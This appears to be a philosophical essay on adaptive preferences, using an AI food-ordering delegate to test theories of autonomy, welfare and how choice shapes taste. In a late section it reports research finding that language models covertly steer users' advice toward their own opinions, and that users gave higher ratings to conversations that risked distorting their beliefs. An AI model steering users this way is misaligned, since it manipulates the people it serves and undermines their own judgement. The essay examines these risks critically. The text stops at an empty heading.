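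Suppose that in January Ines thinks the best dinners are sour, spicy and shared from one big plate. If she still thinks so in December, her preference for Thai food doesn't fit her own standards, which favour Ethiopian food. If she has also come to care about dinner being light and quick, her preference fits her standards again.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) builds on Bovens's work but finds an error in the way people change their reasons. Its example is a car buyer who values fuel efficiency above an elegant interior because of a long daily commute. If the efficient car is unavailable, that doesn't give the buyer a reason to care more about the interior, since the commute is just as long. The buyer could end up with reasons that match the new preference perfectly and still have made a mistake in changing them.

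David Zimmerman makes a related complaint in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003). According to Colburn, Zimmerman thinks that Bovens is wrong to focus on the content of preferences and so ignores important variants of adaptation. A fox who decides that fruit in general is poor food illustrates the problem. His preferences about these grapes now fit his wider views, but only because he has deceived himself more thoroughly.

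Zimmerman also denies that people are always autonomous when they change their preferences on purpose. Someone may deliberately resign herself to oppressive conditions, which he calls self-abnegation, and this can compromise her autonomy too. He contrasts it with character building, in which a person's own values guide the change, but says it is unclear exactly how the two differ. The Ines who set out in February to enjoy whatever arrived does not fit clearly into either category. She acted deliberately, but mostly because correcting the delegate was a nuisance, and nothing in the story suggests that she valued becoming someone who loves Thai food. But she was hardly oppressed, since she could have changed the order just by asking.

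In his later work, Bovens distinguishes changes of taste, of belief and of frame, meaning how a person looks at something. He imagines a friend who used to fly from New York to Boston for work and pitied people who had to take the train. Then her company changes its policy, and a year later she says the train is quite nice. She may have grown used to it, she may now believe, rightly or wrongly, that flying takes longer, or she may have started thinking about carbon emissions.

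Bovens finds deliberate changes of taste and frame mostly innocent, while many deliberate changes of belief look like self-deception. But he warns that people can become too good at coping. Someone who is badly underpaid might develop simple tastes when she ought to ask for a raise.

### Enoch on wrongs in a preference's history

None of these tests depends on why the delegate favoured Thai food. If a Thai restaurant chain had secretly paid for the early lead, Ines might be furious to learn this and still love green curry, because familiarity would have the same effect whoever had paid. Her taste would pass Colburn's test. Anyone who thinks the payment matters needs an account that considers how other people treated her.

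*False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) gives an account of autonomy as part of a theory of consent. Consent can turn what would have been a theft into a gift, and Enoch thinks it has this power mainly because it is valuable for people to shape their own lives. But oppressed people sometimes consent to their oppression, and their consent doesn't make it acceptable. To explain this, he distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it, and she has nonalienation if her own values and deep commitments determine it. Ines has sovereignty over her dinners because she can change the order whenever she likes, so any loss of autonomy would have to be a loss of nonalienation.

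Enoch's central example is a woman in a patriarchal community who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She fully identifies with her preference to do this, so she passes Frankfurt's test, but Enoch thinks the harmony among her desires shows how deep the oppression goes. He doesn't think the problem is what she prefers alone, because a woman in a society without such norms might make the same sacrifice out of love, and the choice could be entirely her own. He concludes that a preference is less than fully autonomous when an injustice toward the person shaped it in the appropriate way. The loss of autonomy is a matter of degree, and a person may later make the preference her own by endorsing it autonomously, perhaps with a full understanding of how she came by it.

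He illustrates the limits of "the appropriate way" with a kidnapping. Someone locks him in a room for years with a piano and little else, and he develops a love of playing that lasts after his release. The kidnapping was a grave injustice, and he would never have taken up the piano without it, but his love of the piano still seems to be his own because the injustice was incidental to how he came to love it.

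If Ines's delegate made an honest mistake, it is hard to find any injustice, so Enoch's criterion gives no reason to doubt that her taste is her own. If the company took secret money from the Thai chain, it may well have wronged her. Her taste would then resemble the kidnapped man's, since she came to love the curry by eating it. But the kidnapper didn't care whether his prisoner learned the piano, whereas the chain paid so that customers would acquire a taste for its food, which seems to make the wrong less incidental to her taste. Enoch concedes that he has no general rule for such cases, and either conclusion about this one could be reasonable.

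Even if the payment made Ines's taste less autonomous, it might not make tonight's dinner any worse for her. Enoch notes that if preferences are like itches, their history makes no difference, because an itch is a reason to scratch wherever it came from. A craving for curry seems more like an itch than a commitment to a career does. Being the author of one's life also matters mainly in larger decisions, so a delegate that only orders dinner threatens it less than one that influences whom a person marries or what work she does.

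Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, raises two objections to Enoch's criterion, one of which is a counterexample. A gay man who prizes self-sufficiency lives in a violently homophobic society and reluctantly joins a group of activists because he can't change anything alone. Over time he comes to prefer collective action, even to succeeding by himself. Oppression shaped this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the man's choices nonautonomous.

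He also objects that the criterion may be circular. He imagines a society that offers women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and in which both come to want the roles on offer. Whether the society is unjust depends partly on whether the preferences it satisfies are adaptive in the bad way, which on Enoch's account depends on whether the society is unjust. Pettigrew worries that there may then be no fact of the matter about either.

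A delegate that gives Ines a taste for Thai food and then satisfies it creates the same difficulty. We can avoid the circular reasoning if we can identify a wrong without first deciding whether her taste is her own, as we could if the company had lied to her about taking payments. In the ordinary version of her story, the company tells no such lie, so the criterion does little to help us decide whether the delegate's influence was acceptable.

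### Attention to the thing itself

Richard Pettigrew's own answer, in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), is that the mechanism by which a preference forms is what matters. His example of a good mechanism is Holt, who never wanted children but has one under heavy pressure from society and a partner. While raising the child, Holt comes to see imaginative play, which once seemed dull, as a way of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective, despite the unjust pressure at the start.

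He contrasts Holt with someone who agrees to risky surgery after a lifetime of hearing that only productive lives have value. The patient has room to decide but lacks access to other ways of thinking. Someone whose society punishes her for wanting anything for herself has little room to decide. Holt had both room to decide and access to other ways of thinking, because Holt's preference came from close attention to the child.

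Pettigrew is writing about unjust social pressure. Ines faces none, since nobody punishes her for disliking a dinner, but his distinction is still useful. The delegate has given her a year of close contact with Thai food. Her liking for it resembles Holt's change of heart if she paid attention to what she was eating, and less so if she ate in front of the television and merely got used to it. In either case, her liking for Thai food may be more fully her own than her ranking of it above Ethiopian, because she had no contact with Ethiopian food that year.

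### What a recommender gets wrong about its user

The second-order desires in Frankfurt's theory also matter for how a delegate learns. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) studies recommender systems, the software that selects what people see on social media. Brown treats authenticity as having several dimensions and concentrates on two. Volitional alignment means acting on desires one endorses, and self-understanding includes knowing which desires those are.

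Brown argues that current recommenders work against volitional alignment because they rely on behaviour. A simplified formula for scoring a post, which Brown takes from a guide to how platforms work, looks like this:

score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − penalties

Here *P* is the predicted probability that the user will take the action in brackets, and the penalties cover fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. The positive terms all predict behaviour, but none measures whether the user wants to be someone who behaves that way. A person who stops at a video for twelve seconds may enjoy it, may think it a waste of time, or may have looked up because a spouse was talking.

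An experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, which Brown cites, suggests that the gap between how much people use their phones and how much they want to use them can be large. Participants could set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. The limits cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks.

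It is less clear that this applies to dinner, which seldom tempts people the way a phone does. Ines's ratings are also more deliberate than twelve seconds of viewing. But five stars for a curry shows only that she liked it. She may still wish she cooked more or were more adventurous.

Brown also thinks recommenders can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle warns against deferring to algorithms about one's own mind, because what a person believes and wants is up to her. Brown replies that House didn't defer, because the recommendations prompted her to ask a question that she then answered herself.

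But people can also draw false conclusions from what they are shown. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman whose feed fills up with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and limits contact with her conservative relatives. She might be getting the posts only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population. Farah can't tell, because the system doesn't show why it selected them.

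Ines makes the same mistake if she decides that she must be someone who likes Thai food because the delegate keeps sending it. Her colleague's visit reveals as little about her tastes as Farah's address does about Farah's beliefs. But Farah moves away from what the feed seems to imply about her, whereas Ines gets used to what the delegate sends, so its wrong guess about her may come true.

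## The view that the person can be worse off while satisfied

Ines may be worse off for having acquired a taste for Thai food, even if the taste is entirely her own. A critic can think so without faulting how the taste formed. The critic compares her life with others she could have had, using some standard other than the preference she ended the year with.

The best-known standard of this kind comes from the capability approach, which judges lives by what people are able to do and be. Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen each developed a version of it, mostly with poverty and the treatment of women in mind. Their examples are people who lack food, safety or fair pay, so it isn't obvious that the approach applies to someone who has a good dinner.

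### Sen's widows

Sen objects to judging lives by happiness or satisfied desires because deprived people often learn to want less. In the LibreTexts chapter, Robeyns quotes Sen's description of someone who is hungry, homeless and ill but still scores well on either measure, having learned to "take pleasure in small mercies".

His most striking evidence is a survey that Nussbaum describes in *Women and Human Development* (2000). In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked people near Calcutta about their health. Among the widowers, 45.6 per cent called their health "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, and none of them chose "indifferent". Yet widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. In Nussbaum's account, the contrast depends on how widows generally fared, not on medical examinations of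 the women surveyed.

Nussbaum adds that adaptation can work in the other direction. People used to having someone look after them may be unusually discontented once that person is gone. Ines might react the same way if the company behind her delegate closed.

Sen also argues that when a person can't get the nourishment she needs, the failure matters in itself and not only because she minds it, so it would matter even if she had adapted perfectly. This argument is more relevant to Ines, because nobody doubts that she is content. A better survey wouldn't uncover a hidden complaint, since any loss she has suffered is one she doesn't miss.

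### Jayamma's wages and Nussbaum's singing

The kiln where Jayamma hauled bricks paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children, and she also did all the housework. According to Nussbaum, Jayamma didn't think any of this was wrong. Baber replied that Jayamma would still have taken a better job, but Nussbaum is also asking what follows if we let people's existing preferences settle what is good. In that case, an unjust wage should stay as it is because Jayamma has accepted it.

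Nussbaum thinks women in this position must learn both that their situation is bad and that they have a right to a better one. Vasanti, who stayed for years in a violent marriage, always knew that the violence was bad but only later came to see it as a violation of her rights. Jayamma had learned neither. The women in Andhra Pradesh learned both through the government programme, and afterwards they were happy with the improvements and wouldn't have chosen to go back. Nussbaum gives this some weight because she thinks a theory of the good can't ignore what people want once they have tried the alternatives.

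Nussbaum doesn't condemn every adaptation. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she gave up the wish when she found she couldn't be. Children who want to fly like birds give that up too. These changes resemble the fox's, since people make them because they can't have what they wanted, and Nussbaum thinks they are often for the best. They differ from Jayamma's case in the importance of the thing given up. People have a right to fair treatment and clean water but not to a career in opera. Nussbaum concludes that Elster needed a theory of justice and central goods, and that no account of the psychology could replace it.

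By this reasoning, Ines has little to complain about, since Ethiopian food is even less of a central good than opera. Nussbaum is also mainly concerned with which preferences can justify basic political principles, such as constitutional guarantees, and she allows that appeals to preference may be valuable elsewhere.

### Khader's reasons for leaving autonomy out

The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), builds a standard of well-being into the definition. A preference is adaptive in her sense if it meets three conditions:

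1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it in conditions that don't support basic flourishing.
3. She might be persuaded to change it by examining it critically and living in better conditions.

Khader leaves self-deception and lack of autonomy out of the definition for several reasons. She finds accounts of autonomy based on how a person reasons implausible, useless to development workers or morally objectionable. Accounts that require autonomous people to hold particular values would lead those workers to encourage women to abandon their own value systems. On either kind of account, saying that a woman lacks autonomy places the fault in her attitudes, when the problem is her deprivation.

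One of Khader's examples is a woman who accepts the risk of HIV because refusing her husband could cost her an income and her physical safety. The woman has made a reasonable decision among terrible options, though an outsider might think that she doesn't care about her health or can't stand up for herself. Khader also argues that people with adaptive preferences fail to want what is good for them in some parts of their lives but insist on it in others, so anyone trying to help them can build on what they already want.

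A review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Khader draws a conclusion about what these preferences are from premises about how we should treat people. The objection seems right. It may be insulting and useless to tell a woman that her preference isn't her own, but the claim could still be true, and she could fail Colburn's independence condition whether or not anyone ought to mention it. Khader's argument works better as a reason to separate the question of whether someone is worse off from the question of whether her preference is her own. We can ask whether Ines is worse off without first working out whether she learned to love curry or just got used to it.

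But Khader's definition doesn't cover Ines. Her dinners are consistent with basic flourishing, and she formed her taste in a comfortable flat with a menu she could change at any time.

### A strong and a weak version

To reach Ines, the view needs a standard that applies to people who already have the basics. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), which applies the capability approach to AI assistance, takes the standard from the person's own values. It starts with the set *Q* of lives a person could achieve, each described by what she would do and be in it. A function *v* then scores each life separately on each thing she values. The lives she may have reason to pursue are

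*M*(*Q*, *v*) = {*b* in *Q* : there is no *b*′ in *Q* with *v*(*b*′) ≻ *v*(*b*)}

where ≻ means that one life scores at least as well on everything she values and better on something. Nobody has to decide how much health is worth in units of pleasure. The paper notes that for most adults who don't live in poverty or under severe oppression, all the lives in this set will be above the threshold of basic entitlements.

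Suppose Ines values pleasure, health and satisfying her curiosity. A week of Thai dinners scores 8, 5 and 2 on these values. A week with five Thai dinners and two unfamiliar ones scores 8, 5 and 6, and a week of Ethiopian dinners scores 6, 7 and 2. The mixed week is better than the all-Thai week because it satisfies her curiosity more and is no worse for her pleasure or health. The Ethiopian week can't be ruled out in the same way, since it is the healthiest of the three. So by her own values Ines has made a mistake in eating only Thai food, but the scores don't establish whether Thai or Ethiopian food is better for her.

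This weak version of the view counts only losses judged by the person's own wider aims. A strong version ranks tastes by an objective standard, whatever she cares about. Nussbaum's claims about clean water are strong in this sense, and few people would reject them. A strong claim about dinner would be that a varied diet makes life better even for someone who doesn't care about variety, which is much harder to believe.

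The strong version has an advantage when the person's wider aims have shrunk along with her taste. Nussbaum makes a related point against the philosopher Richard Brandt, who hoped to correct people's desires by repeatedly confronting them with the facts, without bringing in outside values. Brandt discusses a rich man who grew up fatherless in the Depression and is now so obsessed with saving for his old age that he eats stale bread and makes his family unhappy. Brandt thought the man's desire for money was exaggerated and would fade once he understood its cause. Nussbaum asks how anyone could tell that it was exaggerated without a view about how much money is worth wanting. A defender of the weak version could point to the family's unhappiness, but only if the man cares about it. If he doesn't, the weak version gives us no way to criticise him on his own behalf.

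### Dinners

Ines might be missing dinners that she would enjoy as much and that would suit her health or curiosity better. This kind of loss is usually small and easy to reverse, and it depends on facts about Ines that an outsider can easily get wrong.

Khader warns development workers about mistakes that a critic of Ines's dinners could also make. One is to assume that a choice among the available options shows everything a person prefers, as if a year of Thai orders meant that Ines wouldn't want anything else. Another is to overlook trade-offs, since Ines may know that the dinners are monotonous and accept this because they arrive in twenty minutes and leave her evenings free. A third is to confuse difference with deprivation. Plenty of people eat much the same thing every night and live well, and a critic who pities them may only be expressing a personal preference for variety.

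### News

The stakes are higher if the delegate also picks Ines's news. If she often opens short, angry pieces about crime, it might send more of them until she finds anything longer tedious. She may miss some better journalism, and she could also lose the ability to judge for herself, because she uses what she reads to decide what is true and what deserves her attention. Unlike a year of curry, which leaves her able to judge a stew, a year of crime stories may convince her that nothing else matters much.

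Not every lost ability is a loss of this kind. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out that people who rely on satellite navigation forget how to steer by the stars but are no less in charge of their lives. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to her or to act on her values. Forgetting how to plan a week's meals would therefore not disempower Ines, but if she stops comparing one report with another, she loses a skill she needs to form accurate beliefs.

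In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) uses terms from Sen and Nussbaum to describe the danger that a delegate might pursue a person's stated aim while gradually reducing her capacity to revise it. Ruan denies that satisfying a preference the system has induced amounts to flourishing, which would require a commitment that she formed with good information, endorsed on reflection and remained able to change. This is an argument about what we should value, not evidence that delegates have narrowed anyone's capacities.

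Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, and they studied chats rather than news feeds, but the finding is a reason not to treat Ines's high ratings for her news as a sign that it is doing her good.

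The weak version is enough to explain what is wrong here. Almost everyone wants their beliefs about the world to be true, including people who enjoy angry stories about crime. If the stories leave Ines thinking her street is far more dangerous than it is, she is worse off by one of her own aims, however much she likes reading them.

Such losses are harder to find because she won't report them. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's long-term well-being, suggests contacting users days or weeks later and using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Sen's objection applies to that scale as much as to a star rating, because someone who has adapted will also say she is satisfied with her life. The paper also proposes testing whether repeated conversations entrench a belief or deepen a user's reliance, which is more promising because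 the results wouldn't depend on how content the user feels.

### Careers and friends

Suppose next that Ines lets the delegate find her job openings and manage her invitations. She had thought vaguely about retraining as a nurse, but the delegate sends her office jobs because she once clicked on several. It accepts drinks with colleagues, which she tends to enjoy, and declines weekends with old friends who live far away. Five years later she likes her work and her colleagues. Retraining now looks too expensive, and her old friends have stopped inviting her.

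She can't get these options back as easily as she can replace a curry. In the terms of *Beneficent Intelligence*, her set *Q* has shrunk. She may well have chosen the best life left in it, so her choice would pass the test that ruled out the all-Thai week. To see the loss, we have to compare the lives she could lead now with those she could otherwise have led. The capability approach suits this comparison because it values what people could do as well as what they end up doing.

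There is evidence that people free to choose otherwise do adapt their plans on this scale. Robeyns reports that Tania Burchardt studied sixteen-year-olds in the 1970 British Cohort Study who could stay in full-time education. Whether they stayed was strongly related to their past deprivation and experience of inequality. Their situation was much closer to Ines's than to that of the widows of Bengal, although disadvantage, rather than software, shaped their choices. Robeyns also cites David Clark, who found only limited support for the adaptation argument in development research.

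Sharma and colleagues found that risky exchanges were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the answers word for word, sometimes with instructions about how many hours to wait. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". Such regret is a sign of loss by the person's own standards. But the study's definition of disempowerment leaves out the slower loss in Ines's case. Someone who values close friendships, sees her situation accurately and acts on her values isn't disempowered by that definition, even if her circumstances make such friendships hard to keep.

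A smaller range of options isn't always worse. Anyone who becomes a surgeon gives up many other possible lives, and most surgeons don't regret it. On the weak version, Ines has lost something only if nursing or the old friends mattered to her, or if she wanted to keep her options open. On the strong version, the range has value even if she never cared about it. The strong version is more plausible here than in the dinner case, because a thirty-year-old can't know which options she will want at forty-five.

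### Paternalism, and a company as the judge

Critics have long asked what right feminists have to tell women what is good for them. Part of Nussbaum's answer is that governments should aim at capability and let people decide whether to use it, so a woman with enough food can still choose to fast. A delegate could follow the same rule by keeping Ethiopian restaurants among the options it shows without ordering from them. Nussbaum says aiming at capability avoids the problem only "to some extent", because deciding which capabilities matter still goes against what some people want.

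Khader answers that an outsider who suspects a preference is adaptive should start with a deliberately vague idea of flourishing, then work out with the woman concerned what flourishing would mean for her and what would have to change. If her choice is a reasonable response to bad conditions, the outsider should try to change the conditions rather than the preference. Khader admits that this doesn't resolve cases in which someone really doesn't want to flourish.

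A judgement about someone's welfare doesn't by itself give permission to interfere with it. A friend may think that Ines is in a rut and say nothing, or say so once and let it go. A delegate can't keep its assessment separate from its actions if the same software both makes the assessment and orders her dinner.

Khader's method needs an honest conversation partner, and current software may not be one. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer advice toward opinions of their own, although all six that it evaluated could argue either side of a question at nearly full strength. When a model asserts its own position whatever the user asks for, its developer has control. A model that simply adopts the user's view isn't a good alternative, because it leaves her more confident in a view that hasn't been tested. If Ines discussed her diet with a delegate that covertly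 steered her, she might adopt the company's opinion and believe that she had worked it out for herself.

An AI system's wording can hide the judgement behind a claim that someone is worse off. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a system that infers people's motivations from their behaviour, warns that AI systems often phrase subjective judgements too authoritatively for users to recognise them as such. It suggests letting users edit what the system proposes. For example, a message telling Ines that her diet lacks variety reads like a fact about nutrition, but it depends on someone's judgement of how much variety is enough.

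In such situations, a model specification (a written statement of how an AI model should behave) in *SIGMA* (2026) directs the model to point out risks the person may not have considered and then respect her choice. This rule works well when Ines asks for something, but it gives less guidance to a delegate that orders before she asks, because the delegate has already made the choice for her.

The charge of paternalism is therefore hardest to answer if a company builds the strong version into its product. One firm's idea of a good life would shape the meals, reading and friendships of all its customers, few of whom would have any say in it. The weak version gives the company less control, because Ines can correct a mistake about her own aims. If the delegate tells her that she wanted to be more adventurous, she can answer that she never cared much about food. But the company still controls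 which of her aims the delegate brings up. If a Thai chain pays the company for orders, the company has a reason to make the delegate mention her wish for quick dinners and leave out her wish to try new things.

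## Whether tastes move toward what a system supplies

All three views of Ines's case assume that a year of Thai dinners could change what she likes. If it didn't change her tastes, the delegate served her badly, and we can explain why without a theory of adaptive preferences. Psychologists have studied whether people come to like what they end up with since the 1950s, but mostly in short laboratory sessions with people who made their own choices.

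Different changes can look alike in a delegate's records. Ines might eat more Thai food just because it arrives, or she might expect to enjoy it more because she has learned which restaurants are good. A change in how much she likes Thai food would instead show in how much she enjoys a dish while eating it, or in what she picks when she knows Thai food and the alternative well and can have either.

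### Liking what one has chosen

The psychologist Jack Brehm ran the founding experiment in 1956. Participants rated some household objects, chose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rated the objects again. They now rated the chosen object higher and the rejected one lower, which psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains that turning down something attractive is uncomfortable, and that thinking less of it afterwards relieves the discomfort. Daryl Bem proposed instead that people learn their own tastes partly by watching what they do, much as they would learn a stranger's.

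Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that Brehm's design would produce the same pattern even if choosing changed nothing. Suppose Ines's liking for pad thai stays at 7.4 out of 10 and her liking for green curry at 6.6. Ratings are rough, so she first gives both dishes a 7. If she then has to choose, she will usually take the pad thai, because she likes it more. When she rates the dishes again, her ratings will on average be 7.4 and 6.6. A psychologist would record the new gap of 0.8 as a change of preference, even though her tastes stayed the same.

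Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the paradigm with 80 items and ten imaginary participants whose true preferences never changed. Over 10,000 repetitions, the chosen items still scored higher than the rejected ones on the second rating. Chen and Risen found the same pattern in real people. They had some participants rate everything twice before choosing, and between the two ratings, the items they later chose had already risen relative to those they rejected. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, but the experiment and the simulation don't depend on the proof.

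Researchers have since corrected for the problem, either by subtracting the spread that appears without a choice or by making sure that the choice can't reflect existing tastes. The effect is smaller in the corrected studies but still present. An analysis of 18 uncorrected studies had put Cohen's *d*, which measures a difference in standard deviations, at 0.61. Izuma and Murayama later pooled four corrected studies and got 0.26, where 0.2 is conventionally small. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and estimated *d* at 0.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). It found no sign that publication bias explained the effect.

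Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, did not find the effect with lotteries that paid real money. They steered people's early choices without deceiving them, by pairing a target lottery with another that was plainly better or plainly worse. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery that was not plainly better or worse. Over eight such pairs, people who had earlier taken the targets picked them 6.05 times on average, and people who had earlier turned them down picked them 6.02 times. The analysis covered 586 people, so an effect of the usual size would probably have shown up.

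Lotteries with stated odds may be a special case, since they leave a person little to wonder about. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review how preferences change and conclude that choosing affects them mostly when they are weak or uncertain to begin with. Ines's liking for Ethiopian food was neither, so it would have been unlikely to change this way even if she had ordered every dinner herself.

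### When a computer does the choosing

All these experiments rely on participants making choices, but a delegate chooses for the user. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) tested what happens when people do not choose for themselves. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how happy they would be to take a holiday in each of 80 places, then rated the places again after a choosing task that differed between groups.

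One group of 21 people believed that two destinations were being flashed subliminally, for two milliseconds, and pressed a button for the one they preferred. The screen actually showed only strings of symbols. The computer then displayed two destinations, usually ones the person had rated equally, and put a star above the one on the side she had picked. Their tastes couldn't have guided these choices, but their ratings of the "chosen" places still rose by a small fraction of a point. In two other groups, of 19 and 20 people, the computer openly made the choice and participants only pressed a button to show which place it had picked. Their ratings didn't change.

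Groups of about twenty would usually miss an effect as small as 0.26, so the lack of change in the computer groups' ratings is weak evidence by itself. Better evidence comes from a regression on all 60 people, which found that the change in ratings depended on whether the person or the computer had chosen. But the effect of people's own blind choices is not firmly established. Izuma and Murayama note that it was significant in this experiment only on the more lenient one-tailed test, and *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* reports no effect of blind choice among 44 people who rated pictures of landscapes.

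A larger experiment points the same way, although it concerns beliefs, not tastes. Hajdu and Krusper (2024), in *How Does Choice Affect Beliefs?*, showed people pairs of imaginary investment portfolios and asked how likely each was to pay out. 340 people chose which portfolio to own, and 362 were assigned one. Everyone had a good hint about which portfolio was better. Choosing widened the gap between people's estimates for the portfolio they owned and the one they didn't by 5.1 percentage points more than assignment did. Being assigned a portfolio had no clear effect. The main estimate uses only the middling portfolios, a restriction that Hajdu and Krusper had not planned in advance.

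Nearly all of the 5.1 points came from people thinking worse of the portfolio they had turned down. The delegate didn't send Ines Ethiopian food, so she never turned it down. She had no rejection to justify, and less reason than the fox in the sour grapes fable to disparage what she was missing.

These results suggest that one well-studied way of changing a taste mostly stops working when a delegate makes the choices. But people can value a thing more without having chosen it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* gives the example of the endowment effect, in which people who receive an object at random ask a higher price for it than others would pay. Ines also chose to sign up for the delegate and chooses to leave it running every night, whereas nobody in these experiments had a standing arrangement they could cancel.

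Her delegate also differs from Sharot's computer, which chose at random. In Bem's theory, people update their view of their own tastes only from choices that seem to reveal those tastes, and participants had no reason to think the computer's choices revealed anything about them. If Ines trusts her delegate's picks as a guide to her own taste, the effect missing from Sharot's experiment could reappear. An experiment could easily test this by telling half the participants that the computer had studied their earlier ratings.

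People generally prefer objects they chose themselves to objects someone else chose. Shang, Tao and Wang (2016), in *Don't Always Prefer My Chosen Objects*, found this preference to be weaker in people with a low sense of autonomy and in people whose autonomy the experimenters had undermined. Someone who has grown used to letting software decide might therefore favor their own choices over its picks less strongly than the laboratory volunteers did.

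### How long the change lasts

If an AI delegate chooses someone's dinners for a year, any effect on their tastes matters more if it lasts after they stop using the delegate. Most research on how choosing affects preferences is little help here, because experimenters usually ask people to rate the options again within minutes. *When Flexibility Is Stable* reports that one early study of job preferences found a change 15 minutes after the choice but none after 90 minutes.

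In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) had 19 people choose between holiday destinations, while a computer chose for another 20. Two and a half to three years later, they got new ratings from nine people in each group. Destinations that people had chosen over an equally rated alternative were still rated higher than at the start. The computer's choices did not affect ratings, either at first or years later. When people had chosen between destinations they rated differently, the chosen one's rating did not rise even at first, so the effect seems limited to choices between similarly rated options.

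This is weak evidence for a lasting change. Eighteen people is a very small sample. The group whose choices the computer made also partly overlaps with one from the 2010 paper, so the two results are not independent. To account for Chen and Risen's problem, Sharot and colleagues also had that group make free choices at the end of the study. Izuma and Murayama object that choices made three years later may be noisier, which would make them a poor basis for comparison. They add that the paper reports no significant difference between the two sets of free choices in the long-term ratings.

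Nobody in these experiments went on the holidays, either. Sharot and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Vroom and Deci in which the chosen option's inflated rating faded after people experienced it, while the rejected option's rating stayed low. Ines eats what the delegate picks, so if a curry disappoints her, she finds out that evening, and the disappointment could undo any boost the curry got from being picked.

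### Mistaking the delegate's choice for one's own

People often fail to notice when they get something they didn't choose. In experiments on choice blindness, a participant picks, say, the more attractive of two faces or the better of two jams. The experimenter secretly swaps the two and asks the participant to explain the choice. Many participants don't notice the swap and explain why they prefer the one they turned down.

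Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe experiments like these as part of the evidence that choosing something can raise a person's opinion of it, even when the experimenter determined the outcome. The experiments are therefore relevant when users lose track of which decisions their delegate made. After several months, Ines may remember the basil chicken as something she ordered. If the app lists it under "your favourites", she has even less reason to remember otherwise, and she may start giving reasons for a preference that began as a software error.

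It is doubtful that such a preference would last. The Singaporean experiment in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reproduced the basic finding with faces on a computer screen, but two weeks later the swaps had no detectable effect on participants' ratings of the faces. However, participants encountered each swap only briefly in a laboratory, whereas Ines would get a reminder with every delivery. The experiment does not show what happens when the mistake recurs three hundred times.

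### Growing used to a food, or tired of it

The most natural way for a delegate to change a person's tastes is through exposure, which requires no choice. People often come to like things more just because they have encountered them before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Robert Zajonc drew attention to it in 1968, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe it as robust across many domains. Since a delegate controls what Ines is exposed to, one might expect her liking for Thai food to grow steadily.

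However, people often come to like a food less when they are given it repeatedly. When 105 people ate a meat sauce at home once a week for ten weeks, they grew noticeably bored with it and rated it lower. The decline was steepest among the 45 who always got the same flavour, milder among the 30 who got one of three flavours at random, and mildest among the 30 who chose from the three flavours themselves. So among people who had some variety, those who didn't choose the flavour themselves seem to have tired of the food faster.

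People can regularly eat some other foods, such as bread and certain soups and juices, and go on liking them just as much. An unfamiliar food that people dislike at first may become acceptable after several tries. Whether liking rises or falls appears to depend on how new and complex the food is, and on how much the servings vary.

Ines could show both patterns over the year. She might come to like an unfamiliar southern curry more over the first dozen servings, while slowly tiring of the basil chicken that comes every Tuesday. A delegate that sends the top-rated dish every night may well bore her, which would break the feedback loop. One that rotates through fifty Thai dishes would be much more likely to keep the loop going, so the better-designed product has more power to change her taste.

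Even a real increase in her liking for Thai might not change which cuisine she prefers. In the earlier example, she began the year rating Ethiopian 8 and Thai 6. Unless Ethiopian falls, Thai has to gain more than two points on a ten-point scale to overtake it. The average changes in Sharot's experiments were all below half a point on a six-point scale. Those changes followed a single choice, and nobody knows whether the changes from repeated exposure would add up or level off after a few weeks.

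### What recommendations change

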